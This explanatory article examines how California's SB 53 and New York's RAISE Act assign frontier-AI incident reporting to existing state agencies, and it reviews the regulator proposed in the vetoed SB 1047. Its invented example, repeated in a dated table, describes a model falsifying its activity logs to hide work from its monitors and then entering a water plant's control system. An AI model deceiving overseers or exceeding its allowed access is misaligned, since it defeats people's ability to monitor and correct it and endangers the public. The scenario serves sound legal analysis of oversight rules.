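# The state agencies that administer California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws

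## What the two laws ask a state agency to do

California and New York each have a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for managing extreme risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois has a similar law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states gave the work to existing agencies rather than creating a free-standing AI regulator. In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which ordinarily handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. In New York, they will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers.

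Both laws work mainly through disclosure, and neither makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the Californian approach "very light-touch". How well the laws work therefore depends a good deal on what the people who receive the reports can do with them.

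### How two states came to share a text

- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have created a state board to oversee frontier AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, having agreed changes with the Legislature.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the bill that makes those changes.
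- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered large, expensive models and left out smaller, specialized ones (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He then asked a group of academics for a policy framework, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency under the motto "trust but verify". The governor's office presented SB 53 as a response to that report and a model for the nation (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). SB 53 still covers only very large models, and it uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047.

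New York's law closely follows California's, though that was not the original plan. The Legislature had passed a tougher RAISE Act by June 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the Legislature will later amend it, through what is known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explained that no formal rule binds the Legislature to these agreements, but no legislature has yet broken one, and Governor Hochul has used them on roughly one bill in seven. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirmed that this compromise became the final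 version of the act. New York's borrowing gives some support to the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) that how California implements its law will matter well beyond the state.

### Who and what the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment, define their main terms in almost the same words.

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so further training can push a model over the threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk at a tenth of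 that threshold, 10^25 operations.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify, so the duties can begin before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts with each new model. Large ones must also publish a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

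An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any threshold, arguing that small companies can also build risky models and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's academics had given a similar warning. This concern is especially relevant to incident reporting, because the main penalty clauses in both acts apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

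New York's RAISE Act further limits its coverage to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts the state's Empire AI research consortium and academic research at accredited universities in New York.

Catastrophic risk has a precise and rather demanding definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

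- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both acts exclude risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The exclusion for public information reflects the academics' advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what search engines and other older technologies already pose.

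Some serious events fall outside this definition. A hundred separate frauds do not count together as one incident. A cyberattack that a human directs from start to finish using a model also seems to be excluded, however much damage it does, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only those carried out without meaningful human oversight.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The developer decides what the framework says, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law in both states. New York requires slightly more of the document, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles"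 each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in both states. In the table below, "weights" are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

| Incident | Needs death or injury? | Excludes behavior in an evaluation? |
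|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights: someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization | Yes | No |
| Realized catastrophe: harm results when a catastrophic risk comes to pass | Not necessarily; property damage above $1 billion can qualify | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | No |
| Deception: the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if the purpose of the evaluation was to elicit this behavior |

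Because of the injury requirement, a foreign intelligence service's theft of a leading model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident in either state if nobody was hurt. Nor would a model's escape from its developer's control if it did no physical harm, unless the model also met the test for deception. California made this choice late. The Assembly committee's list of changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns included limiting "certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm.

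That leaves deception as the only category that works as an early warning, but its wording raises difficulties. The model must deceive the developer, so deceiving anyone else does not qualify under this category. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether its own product has done so. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but those words do not clearly cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of some other ability.

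California's law, SB 53, has a second, wider definition of an incident in its whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks. Under this definition, an incident can involve any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold, and compromised weights count even if they lead only to property damage. An employee whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents therefore works with a broader list than the one that governs the company's reports to Cal OES.

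### Five jobs for an agency

Suppose a developer reports that a model it uses internally has been falsifying its activity logs to hide work that its monitors would have stopped. The state may then have five separate jobs: receiving the report, sorting it by urgency, checking it, acting on it and telling the public. An agency can be good at one of these jobs without having the means to do another.

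Receiving reports is the simplest task. The agency needs a form, a way to confirm who sent each report and a secure place to keep it. Both laws require a reporting channel of this sort.

Sorting incident reports by urgency means working out whether the danger is ongoing, for example whether the model is still running and whether other companies use the same monitoring. Both acts leave the first part of this work to the developer, which has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Assembly committee reasoned that such authorities can respond swiftly in ways that Cal OES may not be able to. That seems sensible for a bioweapon, but a developer that misjudges the danger may send its report through the slower reporting route.

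Checking means finding out whether the developer's account is true and complete. In the case of the falsified logs, somebody would have to examine the original records, question engineers and perhaps run the model again. Under each statute, the receiving body "shall review" incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but neither statute specifies what a review involves. An earlier version of SB 53 provided for independent audits from 2030, which came closer to verification than anything else in the bill. Legislators removed the audits, although the committee noted that they matched the academics' emphasis on independent evaluation.

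Acting on a report could mean warning other developers, referring the case to another agency, demanding a repair or ordering a company to stop using the model. In its opening findings, California's legislature wrote that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislature copied the sentence but shortened that phrase to "monitor effectively". Findings confer no powers, so the difference matters little. The edit is still odd, because New York gave its office a general power to make rules under the act and California gave Cal OES nothing comparable.

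Both laws place their most explicit limits on what the agencies tell the public. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Each agency must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislators, with the incidents anonymized and aggregated. This duty begins on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. A yearly report might show how many incidents the state had reviewed, but not whose models caused them.

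### Who sues

In both states, the attorney general, rather than the receiving body, takes developers to court for the main penalties. The attorney general is elected, runs the state's legal department and does not answer to the governor. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, in a civil action that only the attorney general can bring. The RAISE Act lets New York's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the Legislature first passed set those maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The DFS office has one smaller penalty of its own, $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to register with it or leave false information uncorrected.

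A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. An incident alone does not make the developer liable under these provisions, even if its model kills people, though it could still be liable under other laws.

Under this division of work, one institution receives the reports and another has the power to punish. New York's original bill gave the attorney general a much larger role. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explained that the final version sends developers' reports to the DFS office instead, to align with California. The office must now "consider" passing them to the attorney general. Cal OES may also share incident reports with other state agencies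 but does not have to. Whistleblowers at AI companies can go straight to California's attorney general, who could in principle learn from an employee about an incident that the company never reported to Cal OES.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. By then, the DFS office had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The enforcement unit's remit appears to go beyond the RAISE Act, since Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) described its purpose as protecting residents' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI.

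### Mandate, expertise and budget

Whether a receiving body can do more than store reports depends on its mandate, its expertise and its budget.

An agency's mandate is what the law lets it do. It may be able to demand records, write rules or order a company to change course, or it may only be able to read what it receives and pass it on. Its expertise comes from people who can understand the reports, whether they work for the agency or somewhere it can call on quickly. Interpreting an account of a model deceiving its monitors takes some technical knowledge, and questioning that account takes more, because the company that wrote it knows the system far better than any outsider does. The agency's budget pays for these experts. New York charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering its law. California's SB 53 contains no such charge, so Cal OES has to find the money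 elsewhere.

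## The regulator California proposed in 2024 and did not create

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 proposed a specialist AI regulator for California, the Frontier Model Division, which would receive developers' safety filings, write guidance for them and charge them for the work. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August. Legislators moved the Division to a different agency, placed a board above it, and finally removed the Division but kept the board. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill.

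The regulator mattered more under SB 1047 than it would have under a disclosure law. The bill applied to "covered models", which by June 2024 meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably severe harm. A regulator that set the details of that prohibition would have had some say over which products companies could sell.

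### Spring 2024: a division of the Department of Technology

Wiener first proposed putting the Division inside the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own computing projects. Under the early text of *SB 1047*, the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings.

The most contentious filing came before a model existed. A developer could conclude in advance that a planned model would lack dangerous capabilities, and so escape most of the bill's duties. California Legislature drafts called this conclusion a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". The developer had to certify it to the Division under penalty of perjury. A developer without the exemption had to send three things:

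- an annual certification of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- a copy of its safety and security protocol, the forerunner of SB 53's frontier AI framework;
- a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

The 2024 bill defined an incident broadly. Unlike SB 53, it counted theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, provided the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

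The Division's main power would have been to issue guidance that companies were legally required to follow, although the drafts did not call it regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, reprinted the bill with the deleted passages still in place. Those passages required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's own. Developers' safety protocols also had to meet any further criteria in that guidance, and their certifications had to contain any other information the Division thought useful.

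The Division was also to describe the kinds of AI event that might justify a state of emergency, draft model jury instructions for cases against developers, and accredit outside auditors. Developers did not yet have to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. The drafts set no qualifications for the Division's staff.

Developers would fund the Division through fees, which could not exceed the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would go into a dedicated fund, and the Division could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it. On 21 May, the Senate voted 32 to 1 to pass the bill with the regulator in this form.

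### June 2024: a board to supervise the Division

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the Division two new powers. From 2027, the Division would set by regulation how much computing power brought a model under the law. From 2028, developers could not release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division. Because the Division could now decide who came under the law and how strictly it applied, the committee created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to direct the Division. It also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps).

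The Division's power to change thresholds was limited. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost floor, and the regulations had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. If the Division missed its deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force.

The same amendments weakened the Division in ways that received little attention in the committee's commentary. Developers now only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, along with guidance from federal and other standard-setting bodies. The Division could no longer add criteria to safety protocols or demand extra information in certifications. So when industry's objections to the guidance peaked that summer, the guidance was already much weaker than in the version the Senate had passed.

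### August 2024: the Board without the Division

On 15 August, SB 1047 came before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers the cost of bills and decided on hundreds of them that day. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the hearing, shows that the chair, Buffy Wicks, reminded members that it was a difficult budget year, then announced that SB 1047 would pass with its author's amendments to reporting, auditing and a planned public computing cluster. Nobody at the hearing mentioned the Division, but the bill's successive official summaries, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), show that the next version removed the Division, its fees and its fund.

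In his announcement, Wiener presented the change as streamlining. He argued that the attorney general had always been the bill's enforcer and that GovOps could take over some of the Division's functions. The amendments also removed the perjury provision.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), split the Division's work between the attorney general and GovOps. Developers would send the attorney general annual statements of compliance and, still within 72 hours, incident reports. They would also publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports and send him the same copies, and he could ask for the full versions. GovOps would update the computing thresholds, write binding rules for auditors and issue guidance on preventing critical harm. The Board would have to approve these rules and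 guidance before they took effect.

The Board itself grew from five members to nine, and the amendments tied more of the seats to particular expertise.

| Who appoints | June 2024: five members | August 2024: nine members |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia | One each from the open-source community and the AI industry; one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
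| Speaker of the Assembly | One, with no stated expertise | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | One, with no stated expertise | Two, with no stated expertise |

In June the committee said it chose the seats to bring different perspectives to the Division's leadership. By August the governor's new seats matched the kinds of catastrophe the bill covered. In both versions the governor would have appointed a majority of the members.

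The August text also added rules on independence, which the June text lacked. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. The financial-interest rule would have made the industry seat harder to fill, since it excluded anyone with shares in a leading developer and probably the developer's employees too. The ban on taking instructions was hard to reconcile with another clause, which let whoever appointed a member remove that member at will.

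The drafting showed signs of haste. Annual audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, but GovOps had until 1 January 2027 to write the rules for them. The clause requiring auditors to follow those rules also mistakenly cited the subdivision on computing thresholds.

### What it might have cost

Legislative fiscal staff produced three analyses of SB 1047, two in May 2024 and one in August. The best-known item in them is "increased incarceration costs", which had little to do with running a regulator. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, an article in a newsletter critical of the bill, reported that the Senate's fiscal analysis listed these costs among the main expenses. The newsletter itself guessed that the Division would start with a staff "likely in the dozens".

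Cost estimates for two later Californian schemes give a better idea of the scale. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, much as the final SB 1047 would have. According to a fiscal analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Justice expected this to cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards. The money would pay for eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and outside consultants. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

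The Frontier Model Division would probably have cost more than $2 million a year, because besides reviewing reports it would have had to accredit auditors, revise technical thresholds annually and keep its guidance current. The bill did not specify whether the Division would test developers' claims or only read them, and how far the cost would have exceeded $2 million depends on that.

### The arguments over the Division

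The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists the bill's co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that California needed a clear governance framework to protect its citizens. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a more specific case for a standing technical body when it discussed thresholds. It reasoned that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day turn out to be dangerous, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. If the 10^26 models were harmless, a fixed threshold would swamp the regulator with pointless filings.

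The committee's best example concerned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Under the bill, the original developer of a covered model remained responsible for it until another company had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. But according to OpenAI's documentation, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) could begin to change a model's behavior. That is about one part in 65 million of the roughly 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI had trained GPT-4, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The comparison suggests that the legislators had no good basis for their threshold, though it does not show that so little training makes a safe model dangerous. Somebody would have to revise the threshold as evidence came in, and a legislature is poorly placed to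 do that every year.

Fees also had a practical appeal, because developers would pay for a Division that California could not easily fund itself. Even Hyperdimensional attributed the fees to the state's budget deficit, which it put at $60 billion.

Opponents first objected to the certification. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, complained in April that developers would have to certify a model's safety to the Division under penalty of perjury, and said the certainty this required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It later added that developers had to make the determination before training a model but could not test the model until after training. Wiener replied that perjury would apply only in extreme cases of "lying to the government". CalChamber was right about the timing, however, and the Assembly committee called the arrangement confusing and abolished the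 exemption in June.

The Hyperdimensional article went further and attacked the Division's discretion. Under the spring bill, as the article described it, a model could be covered if it matched large models on "relevant benchmarks", which the bill did not name. The Division would issue guidance on what those benchmarks were, and could so expand its own jurisdiction. This criticism of the spring draft seems fair to me, though it applied much less by June, when the test had changed to computing power and cost.

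The article also objected that the Division would write jury instructions. These would have invited jurors to consider, for example, whether a company's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to its competitors' protocols. That objection is weaker, because the Division could only propose the instructions and California's Judicial Council could reject them.

Anthropic (2024), an AI developer that the bill would have regulated, wrote to Wicks on 23 July offering its support if legislators amended the bill. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that one of its central concerns had been the Division's "prescriptive guidance", reinforced by pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any harm has occurred. By then developers only had to consider the guidance, but a developer that departed from it might still have had to justify that decision in court. Anthropic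 now thought the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but that some of the same problem remained in the auditing provisions and in GovOps's role. The final text supports the concern about GovOps, because its guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' duties.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, worried that regulation would favor the largest companies. Its argument was about how the bill treated models built on other companies' models, and did not depend on who ran the regulator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the broader charge of overreach by pointing out that the bill created no state licensing regime and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

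### The veto

The Legislature passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. In his veto message, Newsom used the phrase "false sense of security" to object to which models the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quoted another of his objections, that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In the same passage, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

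Neither objection concerned the Board. Newsom also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", and the Assembly committee had given much the same reason for letting a specialist body revise the thresholds. The veto therefore does not show that he opposed a dedicated regulator, although SB 53, the law he did sign, relied on an existing agency.

### The Division and the Board as designs

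Neither body could have fined a developer or ordered it to switch off a model. Those remedies would have required a lawsuit by the attorney general, although California proposals in late 2026 revived the idea of a shutdown power. As proposed in June, the Division would have had power mainly over auditors. It would have decided who could issue the certificate a developer needed before release, so it could have raised the standard of checking across the industry without examining any models itself.

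The Division's power to investigate would have been much more limited. If a developer had reported the falsified activity logs in the earlier example, the Division could have published an anonymized report, advised the attorney general of a possible violation and revised its guidance. But the bill gave it no express power to demand the original logs or question the engineers, so it would have depended on the auditor or the attorney general to find out what had happened.

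The final Board would have had even less access to the evidence. Incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, and the bill did not require that office to publish them or share them with the Board or GovOps. The Board's nine members might therefore never have seen a report of a model deceiving its developer, though they would have been well qualified to understand one. The Board would have approved rules and guidance written by GovOps, so the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection overstated its role when it later described the Board as a new state agency to oversee the development of frontier models.

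The drafts required more expertise of the Board than of the Division, for which they specified no technical posts. But a board that approves rules needs somebody competent to write them. The California Legislature did not provide for the Board's pay, or for any staff beyond an executive officer whom the governor "may" appoint, and it required no AI expertise at GovOps. A Division with a good director and a few dozen technical staff would probably have been more useful than a Board of nine eminent members, though the bill did not guarantee such a Division either.

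The Division had the better budget because it could charge the companies it regulated, but it might have struggled to get started. In June 2024 the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would have brought them under the law, so a regulator funded by filing fees could have opened with nobody to charge. The ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) costed dealt with this problem by letting the state advance its proposed commission up to $10 million, repayable from later assessments on companies. SB 1047 provided no such advance, and its August version dropped the fees. Any penalties would have gone to a law enforcement fund rather than to GovOps or the Board, leaving both to compete for money in the tight state budget that Wicks had described.

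## What SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services do

SB 53 brought back the duty to report incidents without bringing back the Division or the Board, so an existing office had to receive the reports. Until September 2025, the bill sent them to the attorney general. An amendment about a week before the Legislature's final votes sent them to Cal OES instead.

### How the job reached Cal OES

Most of what Cal OES now does under SB 53 was first drafted as work for the attorney general. Under the July 2025 text, developers would have reported incidents to him within 15 days. He would have reviewed the reports and could have changed by regulation which developers the law covered. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered that text on 16 July, it questioned in its analysis whether he was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. The committee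 kept him as the recipient and added a faster route to law enforcement. It also worried that if only he saw the reports, officials who could act on a risk might never hear of it, so it added an annual summary and a power to pass reports to the governor, the Legislature and state departments.

The amendments of 5 September transferred incident reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES, but the bill's public record contains no stated reason for the change. A floor analysis from the Assembly committee lists thirteen recent changes and omits this one. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener told members that companies would send certain risk assessments to Cal OES in confidence (CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He did not explain the choice of office, and nobody asked. A witness from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed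 the final amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about the reasons for the amendments.

Speed does not seem to have been the reason for replacing the attorney general with Cal OES. In July the committee wrote that law enforcement could respond swiftly in ways the attorney general might not. In September it wrote nearly the same sentence about Cal OES.

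Two other explanations are plausible, though I found no evidence that either decided the matter. Cal OES already housed Cal-CSIC, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) described as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. The Department of Justice had also told legislators that it could not absorb the cost of the job, although Cal OES's costs were also forecast to be in the low millions of dollars a year. The change moved the reports from an elected official who can sue the companies to an office that answers to the governor.

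### What a report contains and when it is due

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents, and any member of the public may. Both use a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. The California Legislature specified four items for an incident report:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
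- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model.

A developer does not have to identify the cause, attach records, or describe its response. It also does not have to say whether the model is still running, which is probably the first thing a reader at Cal OES would want to know. A careful developer may volunteer all of this, but a report of a few sentences could also comply.

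A developer normally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts by then, in a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. The act partly meets this objection by letting a developer that learns more later file an amended report. Amending is optional, so a report that was honest and reasonable when filed can apparently stay uncorrected after the developer finds out it was wrong.

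Developers must send the 24-hour notice for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to an appropriate authority, which need not be Cal OES. It is somewhat unclear whether they must still file the ordinary 15-day report afterwards, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The Assembly committee understood the bill to require both.

SB 53 protects safety staff at AI companies from retaliation if they take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Cal OES is not on that list. An engineer who used the public portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The drafters may have forgotten to update the list when they changed the recipient of incident reports.

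### The internal-use risk summaries

Every three months, large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Assembly committee called this requirement particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, while the public transparency reports cover only released models.

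The July text would have made developers publish these assessments on their websites, on a schedule that each developer set in its own safety protocol. The September amendments replaced publication with a confidential summary and added the three-month default. A developer can replace that default with "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the new schedule and has no stated power to reject it. The attorney general could presumably argue in court that reporting once a year is unreasonable, but the act does not define "reasonable."

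The duty also covers only assessments the developer has carried out. A developer's published framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, and a large developer must follow its framework, so it cannot easily skip these assessments altogether. But the developer writes the framework, which largely determines how often there is an assessment to summarize.

### An invented incident, with dates

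Suppose the developer with the falsified activity logs is large, the events happen in 2027, and its next internal-use risk summary is due on 31 March.

| Date | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A model working inside the company begins to falsify its activity logs. | Nothing yet, because nobody has discovered it. |
| 8 March | An engineer notices gaps in the logs. | Possibly a report by 23 March, if this counts as discovery. |
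| 10 March | The safety team concludes that the model deceived its monitors in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. | A report to Cal OES by 25 March, if discovery dates from this conclusion. |
| 12 March, 3 p.m. | The team finds that the model has entered a water treatment plant's control system and could make the water unsafe within hours. | Notice to an appropriate authority by 3 p.m. on 13 March. |
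| 25 March | The developer files its report with Cal OES. | The four items, including the fact that the model was in internal use. |
| 31 March | The internal-use risk summary falls due. | A summary of any assessment the developer has made. |
| 20 April | The developer learns that the model also falsified logs in January. | Nothing, though it may amend its report. |
| January 2028 | Cal OES produces its annual report. | Anonymized information about the incident, if Cal OES has reviewed it by then. |

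The developer might reasonably tell the county sheriff or the FBI on 13 March. If it told only them, Cal OES might not learn of the danger to the plant for another 12 days.

The decision on 10 March matters more than any of the deadlines. If the safety team had concluded that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the model had never reached the water plant, the developer would not have had to file an incident report with Cal OES. Cal OES would then have had no routine way to learn that the question had come up. The quarterly summary might have mentioned it, but only if the company had assessed the risk and thought the episode worth including.

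### What Cal OES may do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, though the act sets no deadline for the review. It may then send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending it, Cal OES must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. In the invented case, Cal OES could send the report to the state's drinking-water regulator and to federal cybersecurity officials.

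The list omits other AI developers, although they might be running models with the same weakness. It also omits regulators in other states, such as the DFS office in New York. The act neither provides for nor forbids a general warning from Cal OES that leaves out the report itself.

The sharing clause lets "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" pass on both incident reports and whistleblower reports, as if each office held both kinds. The wording may be left over from the July text, in which the attorney general received all the reports.

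SB 53 requires even less of Cal OES for the internal-use risk summaries. The duty to review and the annual report cover only incident reports, and the power to share covers only incident and whistleblower reports. Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and guard against unauthorized access. The act does not require anyone to read them. Cal OES surely may read them, but if a summary revealed something alarming, staff would have no clear authority under SB 53 to show it to another agency.

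The annual report, due from 1 January 2027, covers the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. It will be hard to keep the companies involved anonymous. San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met the act's thresholds for both computing power and revenue in September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few companies, almost any detail about an incident could identify the one involved, so Cal OES may publish little more than totals.

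### Accepting federal rules instead

SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

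A developer that wants to use the substitute declares its intention to Cal OES. After that, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state one, and failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opted in. If the federal standard stops qualifying, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state regulation, according to San Francisco Public Press. SB 53's clause on federal compliance is narrower, covering only federal rules and only the act's section on incidents. A developer that used it would still have to send Cal OES its internal-use risk summaries, because a different section requires them.

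The Assembly committee thought that the clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. It would also spare companies from reporting the same event twice. But Cal OES could receive no incident reports if the federal recipient did not share them, which would leave little to include in the annual report to the Legislature. Cal OES would be wise to secure an agreement to receive copies before designating a federal rule, although the act does not require this.

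### Powers the law leaves out

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, remarked that the act "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". Cal OES is certainly important as the recipient of information that no other state office routinely gets. "Governing" is too strong, because SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to:

- demand documents or answers from a developer;
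- inspect a developer's premises or test its models;
- order a developer to repair, restrict or shut down a model;
- fine a developer for a late, false or missing report.

If a Cal OES reviewer doubts a company's claim that its model entered only one water plant, the reviewer can call and ask. If the company declines to answer, the next step under SB 53 is to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could obtain evidence through the usual means in a lawsuit. But the attorney general would need some ground for suspicion before suing, and Cal OES cannot compel the evidence that might provide it.

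SB 53 lets developers black out parts of the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It also gives no state official a right to see that full text, whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety plans. Cities and counties cannot create such a right themselves, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

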